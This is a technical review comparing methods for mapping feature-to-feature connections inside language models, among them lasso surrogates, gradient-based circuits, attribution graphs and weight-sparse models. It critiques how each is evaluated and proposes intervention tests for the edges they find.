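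For comparison, five linguistics PhD students judged 200 of the sentences in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* and agreed with the published labels 86.1% of the time on average. The regression gets only about a fifth of the way from guessing to that level. The same paper recommends the Matthews correlation coefficient over accuracy for this dataset. Accuracy favours a classifier that always picks the larger class, whereas the coefficient is zero on average for predictions unrelated to the labels, however unequal the two classes are. Yin and colleagues don't report the coefficient.

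Judged by test loss, the regression behind the graph predicts new sentences worse than one that ignores nearly all the features. The loss is lower when a regression gives more probability to the right label. It is 0.668 at the chosen penalty and 0.628 when the coefficients are almost zero. The graph's regression fits the training sentences closely and is too confident about new ones. Some of its largest coefficients may depend on which sentences were in the training set. Refitting on each half of the data separately would show whether "-self" stays at the top.

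CoLA may be a hard dataset for averaged features. Linguists often make an unacceptable sentence by changing an acceptable one as little as possible, and many such changes involve word order, which averaging over tokens discards.

### A human label is not the model's output

Even a more accurate regression would still predict whether a sentence is acceptable, which it learned from linguists' labels, whereas GPT-2 small predicts the next token. Yin and colleagues write in their ICML abstract that the method shows how features "influence its predictions", meaning the model's, but the predictions of acceptability come from the regression.

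Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example of this gap. Predicting from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents it there. The CoLA label is even less directly about the model, because it describes linguists' judgements rather than the model's own behaviour.

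So the "-self" feature may have a large coefficient because of how linguists choose examples. Syntax textbooks contain many sentences that put a reflexive pronoun where it can't go, such as "Myself saw me." A reflexive pronoun would then help predict the label even if GPT-2 did nothing with it. The ranking also uses absolute coefficients, so the graph doesn't show whether the feature counts for or against acceptability.

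A better target would come from GPT-2's own output. Beauchemin and Khoury describe tests that check which sentence in a pair, such as "The cats annoy Tim." and "The cats annoys Tim.", a language model assigns the higher probability. Regressing the difference in GPT-2's probabilities on the differences in features would at least start the graph from the model's behavior.

Even with such a target, the size of a coefficient is a poor guide to which features matter. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of ranking shortlisted features, using the model's own probability of the right answer as the target. They then pushed the model along each feature's direction and measured the response. The feature with the largest regression coefficient produced the largest response in 1 of 28 combinations of model and task, while the feature with the largest average gradient did so in 16. A lasso over all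 features might do better, but this result is a reason to check its rankings.

### Removing nodes from GPT-2

Yin and colleagues evaluate their circuit with two measures from Marks and colleagues. Circuit faithfulness uses the same formula as the MIB score, except that it sets everything outside the circuit to its average value. It is 1 if the circuit alone preserves the full model's behaviour. Completeness applies the formula to the rest of the model with the circuit ablated, and is 0 if none of the behaviour remains.

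The node test ablates features inside GPT-2 and measures the effect on the predicted acceptability. The scores are similar to those of a circuit found with the gradient method of Marks and colleagues. Because the ablation is done in the network itself, a change to a feature in layer 8 passes through the real layers 9 to 12 before it reaches the final regression. This test is the study's best evidence that the selected features affect something later in the model.

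Marks and colleagues measured both scores on held-out sentences, while Yin and colleagues used the training sentences. The final regression had largely memorised the labels of those sentences, so a high score on the training sentences may show only that the circuit preserves memorised answers.

The measured quantity is also odd. As printed, it is the probability of "acceptable" minus the probability of "unacceptable", averaged over sentences of both kinds. On the training set, a circuit that judged every sentence correctly with certainty would score 0.704 − 0.296 = 0.41, while one that called every sentence acceptable with certainty would score 1. Marks and colleagues avoid this problem because their quantity always compares a particular verb form with its alternative, such as "is" with "are", for a known subject. Reversing the sign for unacceptable sentences would fix the problem, and the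 paper's description may simply omit that step.

The comparison also leaves out the SAE's reconstruction errors, to treat both methods alike. Marks and colleagues found that removing these errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. The CoLA circuit therefore matches a weakened version of the gradient method.

Finally, the node test says nothing about edges, because it keeps or ablates whole sets of features.

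### Removing edges from the surrogate

Yin and colleagues test the graph's edges by introducing edge ablation, which sets a coefficient in the fitted matrix to zero and recomputes the predicted acceptability from the remaining coefficients. They conclude that a small set of edges and the features they connect govern the prediction.

Once the activations have been recorded, this calculation does not use GPT-2. In the earlier example, two features share an unrecorded cause, and the regression gives a slope of 0.8 although neither feature influences the other. When the first feature is 2, the surrogate predicts 1.6 for the second. Deleting the edge lowers this prediction to 0, so the edge appears important. But setting the first feature to zero in the network leaves the second unchanged.

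| Test | What changes | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Node ablation | Features inside GPT-2 | Whether a set of features affects the final regression |
| Edge ablation | Coefficients in the fitted matrix | Which coefficients the surrogate's prediction depends on |

Edge ablation gives the same result for a false edge, such as the one from "hunger/thirst" to "-self", as for a real edge with the same coefficient, so it can't be used to identify false edges. It is still a reasonable way to simplify a graph. If deleting 90% of the edges hardly changes the surrogate's predictions, a reader can ignore those edges when studying the surrogate.

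Yin and colleagues present edge ablation as something the gradient method doesn't offer, but the circuits of Marks and colleagues do have edges, each with an estimated effect on the model's output. Those estimates are approximate, but they come from the network's own gradients.

### Bias-in-Bios: a sparse classifier on one layer

The second use of CircuitLasso is practical. Bias-in-Bios is a dataset of short professional biographies for predicting a person's profession. Marks and colleagues used it to test whether one can remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. They trained the classifier on biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly, and tested it on a balanced set that also had female professors and male nurses.

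The SHIFT technique finds the features that matter to the classifier, then ablates in the language model those that a person marks as unrelated to the task. Retraining the classifier afterwards is optional. In Pythia-70M, ablating the marked features raised the classifier's accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, while ablating the same number of random features left it almost unchanged at 61.8%.

Yin and colleagues replace the circuit with a sparse linear classifier. They average a single layer's SAE features over tokens, fit the classifier with an L1 penalty, and rank the features by coefficient. After a person marks the gender-related features, Yin and colleagues set them to zero in the classifier's input. Each cell below gives accuracy on the balanced set, then accuracy for the worst of the four groups, both in percent.

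| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| Sparse linear probe | 84.0 / 70.0 | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
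| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

The concept bottleneck probe classifies each biography only by how closely the model's representation of it matches a list of chosen concepts.

With retraining, CircuitLasso has the highest overall accuracy of the corrected classifiers on all three models, but it beats SHIFT by only about one point. On Gemma-2-2B, the margin is smaller still against the SHIFT results that Marks and colleagues originally reported, which were 95.0% overall and 92.9% for the worst group, compared with 95.1% and 92.9% for CircuitLasso. Yin and colleagues sensibly treat the accuracy advantage as a side benefit.

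The main result is that CircuitLasso is faster than SHIFT. It took 36.5 seconds on Pythia-70M and 107.4 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 257.6 and 908.4 for SHIFT. With retraining included, it was about six to eight times as fast. These times exclude the manual inspection, which covered 41 to 59 features for CircuitLasso and 49 to 71 for SHIFT. Inspecting them could easily take a person longer than the whole computation, so the saving in total time may be modest.

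The simpler probes are a more serious challenge. When CircuitLasso is used without retraining, the sparse linear probe beats it by at least 13 points on both Gemma models. With retraining, CircuitLasso is slightly ahead, by 4.6 points on Gemma-2-2B and 1.9 on Gemma-2-9B. The two methods are similar, since the probe uses the same SAE features, also with irrelevant ones set to zero. The paper gives no runtime for the probe, although it would be the natural comparison because CircuitLasso is itself a sparse linear classifier.

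None of this tests a feature graph, because the classifier has edges only from the features of one layer to the profession, not between features. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment a demonstration of usefulness. It is sound for that purpose, because the sparse classifier makes the predictions itself rather than approximating another model, so setting one of its inputs to zero removes that input. The experiment shows that an L1 penalty can produce a short list of features for a person to check, and that removing the gender-related ones makes the classifier fairer.

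### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab and colleagues build graphs that do connect features to one another. They aim to show how these features, which they call concepts, interact while GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) works through a reasoning problem. They use three sets of questions: ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (questions with unstated intermediate steps) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). For each set, they train a small SAE with 256 concepts on averaged layer 12 activations from 300 questions. The encoder keeps the 13 most active concepts per question and sets the rest to zero. They then fit a graph among the 64 most frequently active concepts.

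The fit minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty and a penalty on cycles. The paper names the cycle penalty after DAGMA, but its formula is the older one from NOTEARS. The graphs have 226 edges for ARC-Challenge, 260 for StrategyQA and 234 for LogiQA. The paper reports their density as 5–6%, calculated over all 64 × 64 entries of the matrix. A graph without cycles can have at most 2,016 edges on 64 nodes, so the graphs contain 11–13% of the possible edges.

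No edge in these graphs can be a step of computation within a single forward pass, because the encoder reads all the concepts from the same layer 12 state. A concept at one token could influence layer 12 at a later token if the model generated text and read it back in between, but the recordings cover only the questions.

Edges can come from causes that the concepts share, but also from the limit of 13 active concepts, since one concept can enter the list only if another drops out. Meherab and colleagues interpret the shapes of the graphs as styles of reasoning. They attribute the chain-like graph for LogiQA to the sequential deduction that logic puzzles require. Their histogram of question lengths makes this doubtful, because it shows LogiQA prompts with close to zero words. The dataset stores the context in a separate field, and they don't report whether they added it back. If they didn't,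 GPT-2 received almost none of each puzzle's text.

### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

Meherab and colleagues introduce the Causal Fidelity Score to test whether the graph identifies influential concepts. For each comparison, they choose one concept with many outgoing edges and another at random. They set each concept to zero, measure the change in its children, and divide the change for the highly connected concept by the change for the random one. The score is the average of 20 such ratios. It averaged 5.654 over three datasets and five random seeds, compared with 1.032 for a random baseline.

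The paper describes these as interventions, but the equations never run GPT-2. The fitted model predicts concept j as the sum of cᵢ·Wᵢⱼ over the other concepts i, where cᵢ is the recorded activation and Wᵢⱼ the weight of the edge. Setting cᵢ to zero removes the term cᵢ·Wᵢⱼ from this sum. Adding up the changes over all prompts and averaging over the children of i, which the paper defines as the concepts with Wᵢⱼ above 0.01, gives

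Δᵢ = (total activation of concept i) × (average weight of its outgoing edges).

If a concept has a total activation of 50 and two outgoing edges with weights 0.2 and 0.4, the mean weight is 0.3 and Δ = 50 × 0.3 = 15. Both factors were known before the test. The formula would return an effect for every concept even with arbitrary weights, so the score doesn't measure whether the edges are right. The evaluation also uses the same 300 questions as the fit, but new questions wouldn't help much as long as the effect is calculated from the fitted weights.

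The score depends heavily on concepts that have no outgoing edges, for which Δ is zero. To avoid dividing by zero, Meherab and colleagues replace any denominator below 0.001 with 0.001 and cap each ratio at 10. Pairing a well-connected concept with one that has no outgoing edges therefore almost always gives a ratio of 10. They report that many ratios hit the cap and, in their appendix, that most randomly chosen concepts have no outgoing edges.

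If half of the random concepts have no outgoing edges, those pairs alone contribute 5 points to the score, and the other half need an average ratio of only 1.3 for the score to reach 5.654. Among concepts that have any children, those selected using the graph may be hardly more influential than the rest, even when influence is measured with the surrogate.

The random baseline is hard to reconcile with this. Suppose again that half of the concepts have no outgoing edges and that both members of each pair are random. A quarter of the pairs would then compare a connected concept to an unconnected one and score 10, so the average would be above 2.5. The reported baseline is 1.032, with a standard deviation of 0.034, and both figures are the same to three decimals for all three datasets, although the graphs differ. The baseline was probably computed in another way, which the paper doesn't describe.

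The two other comparison methods are also at a disadvantage. One picks the concepts whose activations vary most and scores 3.382, and the other picks those with the largest activations and scores 2.479. Meherab and colleagues call the first "ROME-style", after a method that traces facts through a network by corrupting its input, but acknowledge that their version doesn't do this. Neither method checks whether a concept has outgoing edges, so either can pick concepts with Δ = 0. Selecting by the number of outgoing edges rules that out. The p-values (below 0.0001) show that this advantage is consistent across seeds, as expected.

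The paper's ablation of the cycle penalty has a similar alternative explanation. Removing the penalty lowered the score to about 4.2, and the paper takes this as a sign that the penalty helps to recover a plausible causal order. But a graph with cycles can have edges in both directions between the same two concepts, so fewer concepts may have no outgoing edges. Fewer ratios would then reach the cap, and the score would fall even if the order were no worse.

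Meherab and colleagues suggest choosing the random concepts only from those with outgoing edges. This would remove the effect of the cap and should be the default for anyone who uses the score. The score would still describe the fitted matrix, not GPT-2. Their study provides a compact summary of which concepts in the averaged layer 12 states predict which others on three sets of questions. It could suggest common causes to look for in layers 1 to 11, where a feature can influence a concept in layer 12.

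## Testing an edge inside the network, and when to use weights or gradients instead

Edge ablation and the Causal Fidelity Score change only a fitted matrix, not the language model. To test whether an edge exists in the network, a researcher has to change the parent's activation in the model, rerun the later layers, and compare the child's response with the one the coefficient predicts.

### A procedure for testing edges

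1. Draw a random sample of edges, say 200, from the whole range of coefficient sizes. The largest edges, or those with sensible names, aren't representative of the rest.
2. Pair each edge with a matched non-edge: two features at the same locations that the lasso left unconnected, but that are active about as often and correlate about as strongly.
3. On prompts that the regression never used, change the parent's activation to another value that it often takes. Include some prompts where it is normally inactive.
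4. For a direct effect, hold the other modelled parents at their recorded values. For a total effect, let them respond.
5. Run the network from the parent's location to the child's and measure how much the child changes.
6. Compare this change with the prediction, which is the coefficient times the change in the parent.
7. Across all pairs, report how often the signs agree, how well the predicted and measured sizes match in rank order, and the average error.

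The non-edges provide a baseline. SAE features overlap, so almost any change to the residual stream slightly moves many later features, and the effect along an edge should be larger than that. Testing the non-edges can also reveal missed edges, for example where the lasso put all the weight on a near-duplicate of the real parent.

Depending on the choice in step 4, the measurement is compared with the entry in A for a direct effect or the entry in (I − A)⁻¹ for a total effect. In the three-node chain with the shortcut, these entries are 0.3 and 0.7 for the effect of x₁ on x₃.

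For SAE features in adjacent layers, the other modelled parents are features of the same layer 8 state. To change the tested parent while holding the others fixed, one multiplies its decoder direction by the desired change, adds the result to the state, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Attention in layer 9 should be allowed to change in response, since it also varied in the data used to fit the coefficient.

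If the regression uses activations averaged over a prompt's n tokens, raising the parent by 1 on a single token raises its average by only 1/n. The coefficient then predicts a change of A[i, j]/n in the child's average, or A[i, j] in its sum over tokens. The simplest test is therefore to add up the child's changes over all tokens and compare the total with A[i, j]. Refitting the selected edges by ordinary least squares before the test also helps, because otherwise the lasso's shrinkage will look like an error in every prediction.

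The test takes little compute for adjacent layers because only one layer has to run again. Testing 400 pairs on 50 prompts each takes 20,000 one-layer runs, equivalent to about 1,700 full runs of GPT-2 small, compared with the 8,551 full runs it took to collect the CoLA activations.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the regression gives a coefficient of 0.5 from a layer 8 feature for plural subjects to a layer 9 feature for plural verbs. A researcher changes the parent on one token in each of four unseen prompts and adds up the child's changes over tokens:

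| Prompt | Parent | Predicted change in child | Measured change in child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 → 1.0 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 3.0 → 1.0 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 1.0 → 2.0 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 1.5 → 0.5 | −0.50 | 0 |

The predicted change has the right sign on three prompts. On prompt 4 the child was already at zero and couldn't fall further, so the researcher should also check its value before the encoder applies its threshold. The average error is 0.275, only slightly lower than the 0.35 from predicting no change.

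The slope that best fits the measured changes is 0.3. If the same changes to the parents of matched non-edges move their children by only 0.03 on average, the edge is probably real, but its coefficient is two thirds too large. A shared cause, such as the plural noun itself, could explain the excess.

Rank correlation compares many pairs at once. Suppose three edges and one non-edge have predicted effects of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and measured effects of 0.3, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.03. Only the top two places are swapped between the two rankings, so the Spearman correlation (the correlation between the ranks) is 0.8. This measure ignores scale, so a graph can rank its edges well even if every coefficient is twice as large as it should be.

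### Unnatural activations and reconstruction error

Researchers often use much larger interventions than this procedure recommends. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied how an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the sign of a feature that promotes "A" as the next letter of the acronym hardly changed the answer, but setting it to −5 times its normal value did. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, so they have to overcompensate.

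A negative multiple is a value the feature never takes, so the response to it may reveal little about how the network behaves on ordinary prompts. Measuring the child directly reduces the need for such large changes, because the effect doesn't have to be strong enough to alter the final answer.

Even an ordinary value can be unnatural in combination with others. If a "himself" feature and a "-self" feature are always active together, switching off only one creates a state that no prompt produces. A simple check is to halve the change and see whether the response also halves. If it doesn't, the response isn't proportional to the change, and one coefficient can't describe it.

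SAE reconstruction error causes a separate problem. Marks and colleagues found that replacing a residual-stream state in Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. The usual solution, also used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), is to write the state as the reconstruction plus an error term, then change only the feature and keep the error at its recorded value.

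Keeping the dictionary's reconstruction error in the state preserves the model's normal behaviour, but the error may contain part of the concept that a feature represents. Switching off a "plural" feature then leaves some information about plurality in the state, and the child may respond less than it would if all of that information were removed. A small effect could therefore mean that the feature matters little or that the dictionary captured the concept badly.

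### Zeroing filters while collecting the data

Interventions can also help earlier, when a researcher collects the data for the regression. In a 2018 study of image classifiers, Narendra and colleagues zeroed a random 10% of the filters in a layer and recorded how later layers responded. They added these runs to the ordinary ones before fitting the regressions.

The noiseless chain shows why this helps. With ordinary data, the lasso replaced the real edge from x₂ to x₃ with a false one from x₁. Suppose someone zeroes x₂ on 10% of the prompts and lets x₃ respond. On those prompts x₃ is zero while x₁ is not, so the only perfect fit gives x₁ a weight of 0 and x₂ a weight of 0.5, and least squares finds it. If x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, a lasso with mean squared error and λ = 0.02 gives x₁ a weight of 0.025 and x₂ a weight of 0.45, so a small false edge remains.

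Random zeroing is less effective against a hidden common cause. In the earlier example, the property t drove both f₁ and f₂, and the regression gave a false slope of 0.8. If f₁ averages 3, zeroing it on 10% of prompts lowers the slope only to 0.47, because the other 90% still contain the correlation that t creates.

A better design is to run each prompt with and without the intervention, then regress the change in the child on the changes in its possible parents. In this example f₂ never changes, so the slope is zero. Choosing at random which parents to change also guarantees that the choice doesn't depend on the prompt. One run can change many features at once, though this makes unnatural combinations more likely.

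Narendra and colleagues checked their linear surrogate by using it to classify images:

| Network | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| ResNet32 | 92.4% | 72.7% |
| LeNet5 | 70.6% | 83.0% |

They call these results satisfactory, which seems generous. On LeNet5, the surrogate was more accurate than the network it was meant to imitate, so the two must have disagreed on at least 12.4% of images. ResNet32 has shortcuts that carry signals past some layers. Regressions on only the preceding layer can't represent these shortcuts, which may explain part of the gap between ResNet32 and its surrogate.

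They then ranked the filters of VGG19 by how much the surrogate's accuracy fell when they set each filter to zero in its equations. They didn't compare these predictions with the effect of zeroing the same filters in the network. They could have held out some of their existing runs with zeroed filters for this test.

### Products of gradients

In an open model, backpropagation can also calculate how a small change in any activation would affect any later one. Regression doesn't use this gradient, which is zero if two features only share a cause, however strongly they correlate.

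Marks and colleagues use gradients to score the edges of sparse feature circuits. For an edge from u to d, they multiply the difference in u between a clean and an altered prompt by the slope of d with respect to u and by the slope of the model's output with respect to d. The score estimates how much the output would change through that edge. If u differs by −2 and the slopes are 0.5 and 0.3, the edge scores −0.3.

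Edges between successive residual-stream states need a correction because part of the influence passes through the layer's attention and MLP features, which have their own edges. If the total slope is 0.8 and a path through the MLP has slopes of 0.5 and 0.4, that path accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the direct edge has a slope of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The slope of d with respect to u is the closest of the three factors to a lasso coefficient, so it can be used to check a learned edge quickly. One backward pass from a child on a prompt gives its slopes with respect to every feature in the previous layer. Checking 100 children on 200 prompts takes 20,000 backward passes through one layer. Mapping all 32,768 children on 8,551 sentences would take up to 280 million, although one could skip inactive children if their edges aren't of interest.

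Each score describes one pair of prompts. Marks and colleagues average the scores over a dataset, first summing the effects over token positions if the prompts don't follow a template. When they studied subject-verb agreement, some sentences had a prepositional phrase between subject and verb ("The secretaries near the cars have") and others had a relative clause there. The circuits for the two constructions shared over 85% of their features, so the model seems to handle them largely the same way.

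Each graph still has many possible nodes, so researchers usually select nodes before they score edges. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, about 10,700 to 31,100 SAE features per example had a nonzero score.

Arora and colleagues tested edges more directly. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the edges between them, and measured how well the original model performed with only the top edges intact. Their preferred method, RelP, replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current prompt. It needs one backward pass, while the integrated-gradients method they compared it with used ten.

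They also computed edges both as direct effects, by blocking gradients through the MLPs between two neurons, and as total effects, by letting those gradients through. Direct effects produced better circuits, which preserved over 80% of the model's performance with about 100,000 edges. This makes sense because a graph of total effects double-counts indirect influences, as regressions on every pair of locations do.

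Gradients can still miss the effects of large changes, as EAP did on InterpBench, and those of dormant backup components.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025. The graphs' nodes come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. A transcoder thus approximates a step of computation. The researchers use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

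The graph for one prompt describes a replacement model that uses transcoders in place of the MLPs, keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values on that prompt, and adds back the transcoders' errors. The replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, and its features affect each other linearly up to their activation thresholds.

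An edge is then the source's activation times a weight that sums all the direct paths from the source to the target. If a target's incoming edges are 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3, its value before the threshold is their sum, 1.4. The edges therefore account for the whole input to each feature, whereas a lasso leaves an unexplained remainder. However, part of the input may come from error nodes, which are themselves unexplained.

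Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by ablating features in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They limited each ablation to a narrow range of layers and kept attention fixed, so this correlation doesn't cover effects that pass through changes in attention.

They also point out that direct edges are almost certain to pass such a test. An edge and the intervention both measure the effect of the same decoder vectors on the same encoder through the same fixed attention. The test is more informative about indirect effects, such as whether suppressing A also reduces C when A excites B and B excites C. In a lasso graph, by contrast, even a direct edge can fail, because its coefficient came from correlations.

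The replacement model becomes less reliable over longer paths. One layer after an intervention, its response had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original model's, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

Fixing attention also leaves out the computation that directs it, which can be the most interesting part. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "(B)" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the token "B" in the question. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that computation affected the answer by directing attention.

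Training the transcoders takes most of the compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B. Each graph then needs roughly one backward pass per active feature. Models that already have transcoders don't need the training step. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for open-weight models, *circuit-tracer*, which can compute the graphs and set features to chosen values for testing.

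The transcoder weights can also describe many prompts at once, but they include interference weights. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight V_ij by

E[a_i·a_j] / E[a_j],

where a_i and a_j are the activations of the source and target. A weight of 2 between features that are never active together becomes 0, while a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.3 if this ratio is 3. The result combines wiring with recorded data. It made many connections easier to interpret, but it also ranked some extremely small weights highly just because their features were often active together. It handles inhibition badly too, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

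### Matching decoder directions

One can also build a graph from the dictionaries alone. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) compares the decoder directions of SAEs at different locations and connects features whose directions have high cosine similarity. The comparison covers the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, so it can trace where a feature first appears and how long it lasts.

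Comparing all pairs of features in two adjacent GPT-2 layers needs no prompts and takes about 0.8 trillion multiplications, compared with 18 trillion for a single round of the lasso fit. Laptev and colleagues report that their graphs can improve steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations), because the graphs identify related features in several layers to change together.

In decoder matching, an edge means that two features point in a similar direction, which is good evidence that a feature persists. But if an MLP reads a "plural subject" feature and writes a "plural verb" feature in a perpendicular direction, their similarity is zero and the graph omits a real step. A quick way to focus a lasso graph on possible computation would therefore be to remove the edges that decoder matching also finds.

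### Learning which connections to keep

Edge pruning chooses edges by training. It gives each edge a gate and uses gradient descent to adjust the gates, aiming to preserve the model's behaviour on a task while keeping as few edges as possible. Yin and colleagues note that Bhaskar and colleagues scaled this approach in 2024 to CodeLlama-13B, a code model with 13 billion parameters.

Unlike CircuitLasso, edge pruning optimises circuit faithfulness directly, but it needs repeated backward passes. Because the optimisation is nonconvex, different runs may keep different edges. With SAE features, it would also need a gate for each of the billion candidate edges between two layers. The edges it keeps help the circuit perform the task, but it may also remove real ones. For example, if either of two inputs is enough to produce the answer, the smallest circuit will keep only one.

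The same idea can apply to transcoders during training. An early experiment on Pythia-70M gave every possible connection between dictionary features a learnable on-off switch and penalized the number left on. The switches were the same for all prompts, so the resulting graph needed no cut-off and wasn't specific to one input. Allowing more connections reduced the reconstruction error. However, many features never became active, and errors accumulated from layer to layer even with every switch on. The approach also took its attention patterns from the original model, so it couldn't explain them.

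### Models with few weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains sparse models by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. An edge in these models is a nonzero weight, so there is no surrogate to check for accuracy. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers still had to learn which nodes to keep, with the others set to their average values.

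One of these circuits selects a single or double quotation mark to close a Python string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could inspect every connection.

A circuit for nested lists provided a more demanding test. It measures nesting by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all preceding tokens. The researchers predicted that a longer list would dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as if it were not nested. The full model failed this way, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is much stronger evidence than a high score on the prompts used to find the circuit.

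This approach takes a lot of compute because it requires training a new model, and sparse training is very inefficient. The researchers doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models, and they had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. To study existing models, they also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Those results are preliminary, and an explanation through a bridge again depends on how closely the sparse model copies the dense one.

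### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what their edges mean:

| Method | Meaning of an edge | Main cost | Prompts it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso regression | The parent helps to predict the child | One run per prompt, then the fit | A dataset |
| Sparse feature circuits | Changing the parent would affect the output through the child | Backward passes for each child and prompt | One pair, or an average over a task |
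| Attribution graphs | The parent contributes this much to the child's input, with attention fixed | Training transcoders | One |
| Decoder matching | The two features have similar directions | One matrix product per pair of locations | None in particular |
| Edge pruning | The connection helps a small circuit perform the task | Repeated training passes | A task dataset |
| Sparsely connected transcoders | The replacement model allows the parent to affect the child | Training transcoders and switches | All |
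| Weight-sparse models | The model has a nonzero weight there | Training a new model | All |

For a researcher studying an existing language model, the choice of method depends mainly on how many children are of interest and how strong a claim the graph must support.

| Situation | What to use | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of possible children and no particular behaviour in mind | Regression, followed by tests on a random sample of edges | It covers all the children after one run per prompt |
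| Only recorded activations are available | Regression, with claims limited to prediction | Gradients and interventions both need the model |
| One output, or up to a few hundred children | Gradients | They cost little more at this scale and exclude edges that come only from a shared cause |
| One puzzling answer from a model that already has transcoders | An attribution graph, unless the answer depends on where the model directs its attention | It accounts for each feature's input on that prompt |
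| Two features with the same label in successive layers | Decoder matching, then an intervention on the layer between them | The match identifies persistence cheaply, and the intervention shows whether the layer adds anything |
| Regression and gradients disagree | Interventions of several sizes on unseen prompts | The cause may be a shared influence or a response that small changes don't reveal |
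| Possible backups or redundant causes | Interventions on several components together | Neither ordinary recordings nor single ablations can rule them out |
| A plan to delete or steer a component because of the graph | The planned intervention itself, on prompts like those in use | Its effect may differ from that of a small change |
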